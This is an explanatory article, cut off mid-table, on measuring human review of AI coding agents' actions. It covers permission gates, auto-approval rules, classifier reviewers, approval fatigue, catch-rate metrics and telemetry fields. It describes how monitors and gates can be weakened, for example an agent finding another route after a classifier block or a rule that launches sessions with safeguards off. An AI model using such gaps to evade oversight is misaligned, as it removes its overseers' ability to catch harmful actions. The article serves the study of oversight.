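# Measuring where human review attention goes when AI agents act

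## How an agent's action reaches a person, or does not

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent runs commands on a computer, edits files, sends messages and in some cases spends money. The companies that make agents expect people to check some of this activity, and the software records which actions waited for approval, which went ahead and which someone stopped. Researchers can study human oversight of AI by counting these records, provided they know what each one means.

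Coding agents are a good example of how the checking works. Two widely used ones are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. In both, a language model works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. Each request is one action, and any sizeable task takes many.

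A gate is the rule or software that decides whether an action the agent requests runs, is blocked or waits for a decision. It is separate from the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions to the model shape what it attempts but do not change what the program allows. In practice the gate is a series of checks. Anthropic tells developers who build on its software that the scripts they supply run first, followed by standing rules and the session's settings. Any action still undecided goes to a person or to a program that decides on a person's behalf.

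### One task, from request to merged code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that charges some customers of an online shop twice. The developer can first ask for a plan. In plan mode, the agent reads the code, runs commands to explore it and writes a proposal, but normally doesn't edit the source code. The developer can approve the plan, send it back, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. How the developer approves the plan can also determine how many later decisions a person will see. The options Anthropic documents include approving each edit individually and starting the work in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place.

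Developers who keep the decisions get permission prompts, which let them approve or reject one action before it runs. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows one for most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A typical prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. The developer can attach a comment to the answer. After a no with a comment, the agent continues with the comment as the reason for the refusal, while a no without one stops its turn. After a yes with a comment, the action runs before the agent receives the comment, so the developer can approve an action and redirect the work in the same answer.

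The developer can also stop the agent partway, which can catch an action that never produced a prompt, but only if someone is watching the commands as they run. What a given key does can change from one week to the next. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code gained a key on 17 September 2026 that interrupted the agent's turn to deliver waiting messages. Six days later, the company changed the key to move running tools to the background without cancelling the turn.

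Sometimes the agent asks the developer a question, such as whether the fix should also refund the customers who paid twice. How often this happens depends partly on the mode, since auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Until a July 2026 release, described in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, the question dialog continued automatically by default if nobody replied.

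Finally, the agent uploads its changes and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it enters the project. The reviewer may be a colleague who took no part in the earlier steps. The reviewer sees the lines that changed and can comment, ask for corrections or approve. After approval, someone merges the code. The changed lines don't show everything the agent did. For example, if the agent deleted a test database along the way, they usually won't show the deletion.

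Code can also reach a project without a pull request. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed direct pushes to a project's main branch among the actions auto mode blocked by default. Anthropic now allows these pushes by default, as long as their content breaks no other rule. Auto mode still blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and a project can set its own protection on the main branch.

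### Actions that run with nobody asked

A developer who answered every prompt in that task would still have decided on only some of the agent's actions. The rest were auto-approved, meaning that a setting, a standing rule or an automated reviewer let them run without anyone being asked.

Some actions run without a person's approval because the product allows them by default. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder or searching a file, that it ordinarily runs without a prompt in every mode. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Under its usual policy, it asks for approval when an action needs to go beyond those limits. Within them, OpenAI states, the agent "continues without review", so neither a person nor an automated reviewer checks those actions first.

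Users then add allow rules, which approve every action that fits a pattern. A user can add one by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule permanently and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's folder of code and its history), so one answer can approve hundreds of commands within a week. An approval to modify files lapses when the session ends.

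What a rule allows depends on its wording. A rule for `git log *` covers commands that display a project's history, but `git *` covers every command of the version-control program Git, including ones that discard work. A rule for any command that begins with `python` is broader still, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had a rule of that kind. They also found a settings file that always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off.

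A permission mode changes the gate for a whole session. Claude Code has five permission modes besides plan mode, and Anthropic's documentation describes their main effects as follows:

| Mode | What happens to an action that would prompt in Manual mode |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person answers the prompt |
| acceptEdits | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, run inside the working directory; most other actions still prompt |
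| auto | File edits inside the working directory run; an automated reviewer allows or blocks most other actions |
| dontAsk | The software denies it, unless a rule or script has approved it in advance |
| bypassPermissions | It runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting the user's home directory |

Anthropic tells users to use bypassPermissions mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine. A warning appears the first time someone starts an interactive session with the mode enabled. Once the user accepts it, later sessions skip the warning, so a single acceptance can allow months of actions without approval prompts. OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent mode called full access, which has no sandbox and no approval prompts.

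### When the reviewer is software

An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, standing rules apply first, though the software ignores any broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Most reads and edits inside the working directory then go ahead. Most of the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network operations, go to the automated reviewer, which is a classifier.

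Anthropic gave this classifier less information than a person at the screen would have. In the March design, it received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tool results. Anthropic withheld the commentary so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because it considered them the main route for hostile instructions, such as those in the text of a web page. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to prompting the user.

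Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the equivalent arrangement in Codex with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a person. The counts measure the reduction in interruptions, but not whether the three actions that reached a person were the ones that most needed human review.

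According to OpenAI's documentation, the user is still the default reviewer of approval prompts in Codex. Anthropic has changed the default in Claude Code to auto mode, which it released as a research preview in late March 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By 28 September, it had extended the default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider.

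Organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Runs with no interactive user also start in Manual mode, and the software denies any action in them that needs approval but was not approved in advance. Users who had already set a different default can keep it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers) themselves.

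"Reviewed" in the records therefore no longer implies that a person reviewed the action. Comparisons over time also become harder. Claude Code approval data through August 2026 mixes sessions in which people answered prompts for routine commands with sessions in which a classifier handled most of those commands. The approval rate, the share of prompts that end in approval, could change considerably even if no user became more or less careful.

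### Gated, shown, examined, changed

A log can fail to distinguish four facts about an action: a gate decided on it, the software showed it to a person, the person examined it, and the person changed what happened. Products differ in which of these they record, and none of the first three guarantees the next.

An agent's action can be denied without a person having reviewed it. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete the user's home directory, Claude Code's terminal normally shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software denies the command, with the same outcome as if a person had refused. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it stops showing them and denies further attempts immediately. A setting that Anthropic added on 6 November 2026 denies any action that would otherwise wait on a prompt.

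An approval doesn't show whether the person examined the action. The answer is the same whether someone reads a command closely and finds nothing wrong or presses yes without looking. An unexamined approval is one given without reading enough to notice a problem. Some approvals may be accidental, because Shift+Tab, which ordinarily switches modes in Claude Code, approves the plan when pressed at the plan prompt. People also examine work they were never asked to approve. For example, the acceptEdits mode is for users who would rather read the changes afterwards than approve each one.

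Changes to the outcome are easier to see, but counting them underestimates attention. An override occurs when a person rejects, changes or stops what the agent proposed or was doing. A careful reviewer will rarely override a well-behaved agent. Counting the classifier's blocks together with human refusals will overstate how often people step in.

Automation bias widens the gap between showing someone an action and having that person examine it. It is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation in place of one's own judgement, even when the system is wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which a coin flip determined which of two defensible options an AI agent favoured. The 50 practising analysts in the trial chose the agent's option on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because both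 options were defensible, the figure measures deference rather than error.

Habituation is a decline in a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. When this happens with permission prompts, Anthropic calls it approval fatigue: people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

More diligence alone will not get every action reviewed, because there is too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that reading everything their agents produce would take even the company's non-technical employees half the working week. People will therefore leave most actions unexamined. For many actions this is harmless, since a mistaken file search wastes only a few seconds, but a mistaken change to a payment system can cost customers money before anyone notices. The stakes of an action are how bad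 the result would be if the action were wrong, and how hard it would be to reverse. Because people can review only some actions, it matters whether they review the ones with the highest stakes.

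## What it would mean for review to follow stakes

Review follows stakes when the actions that could do the most harm reach a person more often than routine ones, and when that person stops the ones that are wrong. The gate determines whether an action reaches a reviewer. Whether the reviewer then stops a wrong action depends on their attention and knowledge. The approval rate doesn't separate the gate's effect from the reviewer's, so a researcher needs several ratios, each with its own denominator.

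### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

In an invented example, an agent at a small company requests 10,000 actions over some months. Of these, 100 are high-stakes, such as changes to the live payment system, and 10 of the 100 are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, none of the 9,900 routine actions is wrong. The gate shows 1,000 actions to a person, including 50 of the high-stakes ones, and 5 of those 50 are wrong.

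Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each rejects 30. Ana rejects all 5 wrong actions and 25 routine actions that were fine. Ben rejects 30 routine actions that were fine and approves everything else, including the 5 wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate rate, high-stakes | High-stakes actions shown ÷ all high-stakes actions | 50% | 50% |
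| Gate rate, routine | Routine actions shown ÷ all routine actions | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| High-stakes share of prompts | High-stakes actions shown ÷ all actions shown | 5% | 5% |
| Approval rate | Actions approved ÷ actions shown | 97% | 97% |
| Override rate | Actions rejected, changed or stopped ÷ actions shown | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate when shown | Wrong actions stopped ÷ wrong actions shown | 100% | 0% |
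| End-to-end catch rate | Wrong actions stopped ÷ all wrong actions | 50% | 0% |

The gate rate here counts only actions that the gate holds for a person, not those an automated reviewer decides. It describes how well the company is protected, and by this measure the company's gate favours high-stakes actions, which are about five times as likely as routine ones to reach a person. But routine actions are so much more common that they still make up 95% of the prompts the reviewer spends the day looking at.

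The end-to-end catch rate is the product of two shares:

end-to-end catch rate = (wrong actions shown ÷ all wrong actions) × (wrong actions stopped ÷ wrong actions shown)

For Ana this is 5/10 × 5/5, or 50%. Reading more carefully wouldn't raise it, because the gate let the other five wrong actions run without showing them to her. If the company changed the gate to show all 100 high-stakes actions and 900 routine ones, she would answer the same number of prompts. A reviewer who caught only half of the wrong actions would then match her current 50%.

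Ana and Ben have identical approval and override rates, and overall accuracy barely distinguishes them. Ana makes the right decision on 975 prompts and Ben on 965. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe the same problem for automated checkers in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The chance of a false acceptance is the chance that the work is wrong multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts wrong work. If errors are rare, a checker can accept all of them and still be accurate overall.

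Some published measures would even rank Ben above Ana. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes "escalation precision", the share of cases sent to a person in which the review changed the result or confirmed that the case needed approval. If company policy requires approval for every high-stakes action, all 50 high-stakes prompts count as useful for both reviewers, whether or not anyone read them. Adding the routine actions each person rejected gives Ana 75 useful escalations out of 1,000 and Ben 80. The measure is reasonable for judging whether a gate complies with policy, but not for judging how good the reviewer was.

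Other signals come closer to measuring attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends tracking approvals per hour and the time a reviewer spends on each item, and breaking down the review load by level of risk. If Ben answers every prompt in two seconds, he probably isn't reading the long ones. The framework also recommends inserting known errors, because calculating the share of errors a reviewer catches, unlike the other measures, requires knowing which actions were wrong.

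That knowledge is hard to get. In the example, the five wrong actions that nobody saw are among 9,000 actions that ran without a prompt. An auditor who checked 100 of these at random would find 0.06 wrong actions on average, and so would usually find none. Checking the 50 high-stakes actions that ran without a prompt would find all five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends sampling unflagged cases, with extra samples from the groups where the monitor is likely to fail, and then weighting the results back to the real mix of cases. The numbers are still small, so the estimates remain uncertain. Ana's five out of five is statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 48% to 100%.

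When an automated reviewer and a person both check an agent's actions, the number of errors that get through depends on how much their misses overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a second check depends on its miss rate among the errors that the first check missed. If a classifier misses 10% of wrong actions, a person working alone misses 20%, and their misses are unrelated, 2% get past both. But if the classifier misses mainly subtle errors, and the person misses 80% of the errors it lets through, 8% get past both.

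### Deciding which actions are high-stakes

Calculating ratios by stakes level requires someone to label the actions, and researchers do this in quite different ways. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score individual actions for risk from 1 to 10, using general judgement and no fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses written criteria. Three models rate each tool from 1 to 5 by how much it can affect, whether its effects are reversible and how sensitive its data is. People decide the cases where the models differ by two levels or more.

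*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) labels actions only by reversibility, on a five-class scale from R0 for read-only actions to R4, which includes anything disclosed to outsiders. An action counts as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Reversibility is only one part of stakes. Permanently deleting a worthless file does no harm, while a payment that the company can eventually recover may still leave it unable to pay wages that week.

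Applying such a scale takes more judgement than its definitions suggest. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The differences came partly from questions the definitions left open, such as whether to count the chance that an outsider had noticed a change. The 51% match rate doesn't measure independent agreement, because Sufi was one of the two authors and saw the AI's suggestions while reviewing.

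The usual measure of independent agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everything gets the same label, as agent actions usually do. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged whether 200 agent actions were correct. One marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but two people assigning "correct" at random at those rates would agree on 0.985 × 0.96, or 94.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.955 − 0.946) ÷ (1 − 0.946), or about 0.17, which is poor. The same reviewers agreed 98.5% of the time on whether the actions were safe, with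 a kappa of 0.79.

This is also why raw agreement figures are hard to compare across studies. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people rating the risk of agents' tool calls on a four-point scale gave the same score 91.5% of the time. A reader can't tell whether that is better or worse than a kappa of 0.79 without knowing how often each score came up.

Studies that do report kappa find different levels of agreement on stakes labels. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents and had language models, rather than people, label each one as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. The models played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly compliant. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of the disagreement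 comes from the set-up, since Turan asked the models to take different attitudes to risk. The sample also leans heavily towards difficult cases, including 23 disguised or hostile commands.

Human raters did much better in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Three people labelled 120 tools by their consequences, recording what each tool can do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. Their agreement was 0.88 on the type of action, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, and 0.89 on the other two, measured by Fleiss' kappa. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts who flagged the harmful steps in agents' workflows reached a kappa of 0.82.

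These results conflict less than they seem to, because the raters answered different questions. Yan's annotators described what a tool can do, while Turan's personas decided whether an action should go ahead without approval, which also depends on how much risk the reviewer will accept. People can probably agree on consequences even when they disagree on how much risk to accept, though the evidence is thin because the raters in one of the studies were models. A researcher can therefore label consequences first and then publish the rule that converts them into stakes levels. A reader who thinks every outgoing email is high-stakes can apply a different rule and recalculate.

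Yan's annotators saw only each tool's name, description and input format, so their labels cover what a tool could do, not what a particular action did. For a tool that runs shell commands, the same label covers listing a folder and erasing a disk. Labelling individual actions is harder. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of a database query that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it.

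The stakes of an action sometimes depend on what came before it. Sending a message, for example, is more dangerous once the agent has read confidential files. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, some of them under attack, to test a gate that takes earlier steps into account. It would have held the harmful action for approval in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a gate that only distinguished reading from writing. All 11 additional cases depended on treating the retrieval of a web page as a way to leak data. The improvement came with nine extra prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. Nobody answered the prompts, so the test measures the share of harmful actions that would reach a reviewer, and the share a reviewer would reject remains unknown.

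Labelling errors also distort the measures in a predictable direction. Suppose that in the invented example a labeller finds all 100 high-stakes actions but also mislabels 99 of the routine ones (1%) as high-stakes. Only about 10 of those 99 would have reached a person. The measured gate rate for high-stakes actions would then be 60 out of 199, or 30%, when the true rate is 50%. A low measured rate may mean that the gate does not favour high-stakes actions, or only that the labels are noisy. Researchers need to check a sample of the labels to tell which.

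### Spending a fixed amount of attention

Suppose the labels are good and the reviewer has an hour a day. The arithmetic shows that spending the hour on the actions with the highest stakes is not the best use of it.

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it goes ahead anyway. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. Let d be the chance that a reviewer who examines the action will stop it if it is wrong. With review, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, so the review saves p × d × L. If the review takes m minutes, then:

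value of review per minute = p × d × L ÷ m

To reduce expected loss the most, the reviewer starts with the action that has the highest value per minute and works down the list until the hour is over. A fuller calculation would subtract the loss from rejecting good actions, which Ana did 25 times.

In another invented example, a routine update to the payment system would cost $100,000 if it went wrong, but thorough automated tests have reduced the chance of that to 1 in 10,000. A reviewer needs five minutes and would catch the problem 90% of the time, so the review saves $9 on average, or $1.80 a minute. A script that sends refunds to a list of customers would cost only $2,000 if it went wrong, but the chance of that is 5%. A reviewer needs two minutes and would catch the problem 80% of the time, so that review saves $80 on average, or $40 a minute. Reviewers should check the refund script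 first, although its stakes are fifty times lower.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use nearly the same formula to decide which AI-written answers a person should check. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of the review. They note that ranking by this score is a shortcut. When reviews take different amounts of time, finding the best set is a knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space.

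The researchers tested the idea on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone and by the full score both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But ranking by chance of error picked up about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while the full score picked up about 102. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assigned the values for fixability and impact themselves.

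When Park and colleagues weighted the errors remaining in the test by severity, the full score left more harm in place than the simpler ranking did, because severe errors tended to be hard to fix and so were ranked lower. This matters less for agent actions, because a reviewer who can't repair a bad command can still reject it, whereas the test gave credit only for repairs. For actions, d depends mostly on whether the reviewer can recognise the problem.

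Related work also suggests that review is worth most where it can change a decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compares several ways to choose cases for human review when people can look at only 5% to 50% of them. Under one set of payoffs, a method that estimated how much a person's input would improve the decision did better at every budget than one that considered the payoffs but ignored what the person might add. It had no systematic advantage in a control condition where human input could do little. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehave covertly, in which sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them review everything.

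A system's accuracy doesn't show how much review it needs either. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Simple rules for allocating review capture part of the formula. Microsoft has argued that agents should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Impact corresponds to L and uncertainty to p. The rule leaves out d, so it may send a reviewer actions that are both dangerous and impossible to judge from the prompt. In such cases, a clearer prompt or a different reviewer often helps more.

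There are still good reasons to lean towards reviewing high-stakes actions. The formula requires an estimate of p, which is least reliable for rare and serious actions because few have ever gone wrong. If the true chance of a bad payment update is 1 in 100, reviewing it saves $180 a minute and it goes to the top of the list. The formula also counts a single loss of $1 million as no worse than a thousand losses of $1,000. A company that would not survive the single loss has reason to require approval for anything that could cause it, regardless of the average loss.

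Readers of the logs can judge how well review is allocated by asking whether moving a minute of attention from routine actions to high-stakes ones would reduce the expected loss. In the example of Ana and Ben it clearly would, since 950 of their 1,000 prompts concerned actions that were never wrong. But a gate rate of 100% for high-stakes actions and 0% for the rest isn't the ideal, because some dangerous actions are so reliable, or so hard for a person to assess, that review adds little.

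### When more prompts mean less checking

The formula treats d, the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong action, as fixed. If reviewers tire, each prompt also lowers d for later prompts.

Turan models this with a formula for the reviewer's reliability r, the chance of stopping a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of prompts the reviewer has answered so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability is 100% up to C prompts, then falls by two percentage points with each additional prompt until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With C = 25, reliability is 80% at the 35th prompt, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

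Turan applies this to the 125 actions, of which 83 are dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not have run at all. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gives each action a risk score, and the gate sends every action above some threshold to the reviewer. If the gate sends everything, the reviewer checks 25 actions perfectly, another 40 with declining attention and the last 60 at 20% reliability. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that about 52% of them would get past the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, where each action has its own place in the queue, the figure is 57%.

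Raising the threshold lets some dangerous actions run with no check, but it also keeps the reviewer fresher for the others. With C = 25, the best result comes from escalating 64% of the actions, and 42% of the danger then gets through. The optimum moves with the reviewer's capacity:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
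|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, its slope and its floor, and says so. If a reviewer gets steadily worse with load, escalating everything will almost inevitably turn out worse than escalating somewhat less. The model includes no breaks, so the reviewer never recovers, but it also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Experiments that plant errors among prompts can measure how much worse people actually get at catching them as the prompts accumulate.

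The model is still useful for working out what follows if fatigue is anything like this severe. At the invented company, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw 1,000 prompts in a row would stop an average of 24% of the wrong actions shown. The gate shows only half of the wrong actions, so the end-to-end catch rate would be 12%. If the gate showed only the 100 high-stakes actions, every wrong action would reach the reviewer, who would stop an average of 56%, raising the end-to-end rate to the same figure. The company would stop more than four times as many errors with a tenth of the prompts. This requires a gate that can identify high-stakes actions, which Turan's couldn't do reliably. To send the reviewer every dangerous action, it had to send nearly every safe one as well.

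Fatigue also raises the risk needed to justify a prompt. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting a catastrophic action run and a penalty of 1 to a prompt. With a perfect reviewer, a prompt is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. A reviewer who stops only 20% of bad actions prevents a fifth as much expected harm per prompt, so the chance has to exceed 10%. Even that threshold is too low, because the calculation ignores how each prompt reduces the reviewer's attention to the next one. The 50-to-1 ratio is a choice, and Turan notes that a lower ratio would make the gate less cautious.

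Volume makes the problem worse, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. Jarmak points out that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will produce 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that organisations keep the share of actions they escalate within a target band. Below the band, consequential actions run without review, and above it, escalations use up reviewers' attention. The right band depends on the policy, the threats and the reviewers' fatigue curve, which each organisation would have to measure for itself.

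### Approving actions or being able to intervene

So far the reviewer has been someone who answers prompts. There is a live dispute about whether this is the right thing to count.

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action. The company found that experienced Claude Code users let more actions run without approval but also interrupted the agent more often, which it interprets as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. It therefore advises regulators to focus on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and step in. It advises against requiring a person to approve each action, which it expects would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

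Anthropic cautions that more frequent interruptions could mean that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also says that software is unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. The company expects the shift to be slower or to take another form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in rules that let the agent run with fewer stops.

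Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people stay in a position to intervene for long. They argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared at the rare moment when the machine fails. Someone who has watched an agent write code for a year can still stop it, but may no longer know the code well enough to recognize a dangerous change.

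They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later models on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident summary, training can favour confident summaries, which make the next round of review shallower. A rising approval rate would then look like progress but be a symptom of shallower review.

One objection to this view is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan with many steps. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that users seldom read explanations closely and that explanations can increase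 misplaced trust. Their position paper draws on research about chatbots and older kinds of automation as well as coding agents, and its case that agents in particular erode oversight rests partly on users' own accounts.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues don't want a person to approve every action. They recommend saving sign-off for decisions that need human judgement and letting people review related actions in batches. They disagree with Anthropic about what would show that a person can still intervene. Anthropic points to interruptions, while Mitchell and colleagues want evidence about the reviewer, such as whether they take longer when the agent's work is more complex, ask more questions as stakes rise, and notice planted errors.

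Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument on this point. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention, but a count of interruptions leaves out the occasions when somebody should have stepped in and didn't. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study of a computational biology laboratory, supports the view that intervening is demanding. Its conditions for effective oversight include adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, and sufficient observation of it. A person may have every permission needed to stop an agent and meet neither condition. Passi and Singh also treat auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices, and a log of permission prompts records none of them.

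Some products already combine approval with supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" requires the user's active supervision, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Counting only the confirmations would miss problems that users catch while watching.

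The end-to-end catch rate can accommodate both views if it counts every wrong action a person stops or reverses in time, by whatever route. Suppose Ben approves all five wrong actions at the prompt but keeps the terminal open, interrupts three of the five that ran without one, and restores a backup to undo another. His catch rate at prompts is still zero, but his end-to-end rate is 40%, close to Ana's 50%, so comparing the two only at prompts would badly underrate him. The rate would need to be measured repeatedly to test the claim that overseers lose their skill over time.

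"In time" is the difficult part of that definition. For a payment or a published message, it usually means before the action runs. For an edited file, it may mean within days, but the deadline depends on what happens to the file after the edit. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which someone else changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work.

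## What agent products record about human decisions

All of these ratios depend on the records agent software keeps. Claude Code, Codex and Cline (an open-source coding agent) can export theirs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending usage records to a database or dashboard the customer chooses. The exported records cover decisions fairly well, including many that no person made, but they contain much less about whether anyone read the action before deciding.

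OpenTelemetry has separate formats for metrics, events and traces. A metric is a running total, such as the day's count of rejected file edits. An event records one occurrence, such as a permission decision, with its time and details. A trace links the steps of a task and times each one, so a researcher can see, for example, that a command waited nine seconds for permission and then ran for two minutes. Metrics are enough to spot trends, but a researcher needs events or traces to follow one action from request to result.

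The export is off by default in all three products. Claude Code's traces, which are still in beta, require an additional setting. An empty log may therefore only mean that nobody turned logging on.

### The fields of a permission decision

Anthropic's *Monitoring* reference describes a Claude Code export that records accept and reject decisions as `tool_decision` events. Each event contains the time, the session, the tool's name, the decision and the decision's source. An identifier links it to a `tool_result` event, which the software writes after the action has run.

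Every shell command appears under the tool name "Bash", so the name is little help in judging the stakes. The record includes the command itself only if the company has chosen to log it.

The source field is the most useful one for studying oversight. In an interactive session, Anthropic defines its values as follows:

| Source | What happened | Did a person answer a prompt for this action? |
|---|---|---|
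| `config` | A rule, a setting, the permission mode or an earlier session-wide approval decided, or the tool is inherently safe | No |
| `hook` | A script supplied by the user or company decided | Not in Claude Code itself |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "yes, and don't ask again" | Yes |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose yes, either once or for the rest of the session | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt; the software treats this as a rejection | No, but someone closed it |
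| `user_reject` | The user chose no | Yes |

`config` covers very different situations, and the event doesn't indicate which one applied. A harmless file search, a command that company policy allows and a deletion in bypassPermissions mode can all produce `config`. Claude Code also records `config` when the permission request itself fails. Before version 2.1.216, it recorded those failures as `user_reject`, so older logs can contain refusals that no person made.

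A separate event records changes of permission mode, which helps explain some `config` decisions. But a session that starts in auto mode and stays there produces no such event.

A metric for file edits can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic describes the metric's decision field as the user's decision, but the recorded source can be `config` or `hook`. A dashboard that ignores the source will count automatically approved edits as accepted by a person.

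Interrupting the agent is one of the main ways experienced users intervene, but interruptions are harder to find because Anthropic documents no event specifically for a person stopping the agent while a command is running.

### A session rebuilt from its events

Suppose the developer with the double-charging bug works in Manual mode, at a company that has enabled traces and the logging of commands. This invented session has eight actions:

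| | Action | Decision | Source | Wait for decision | Ran successfully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
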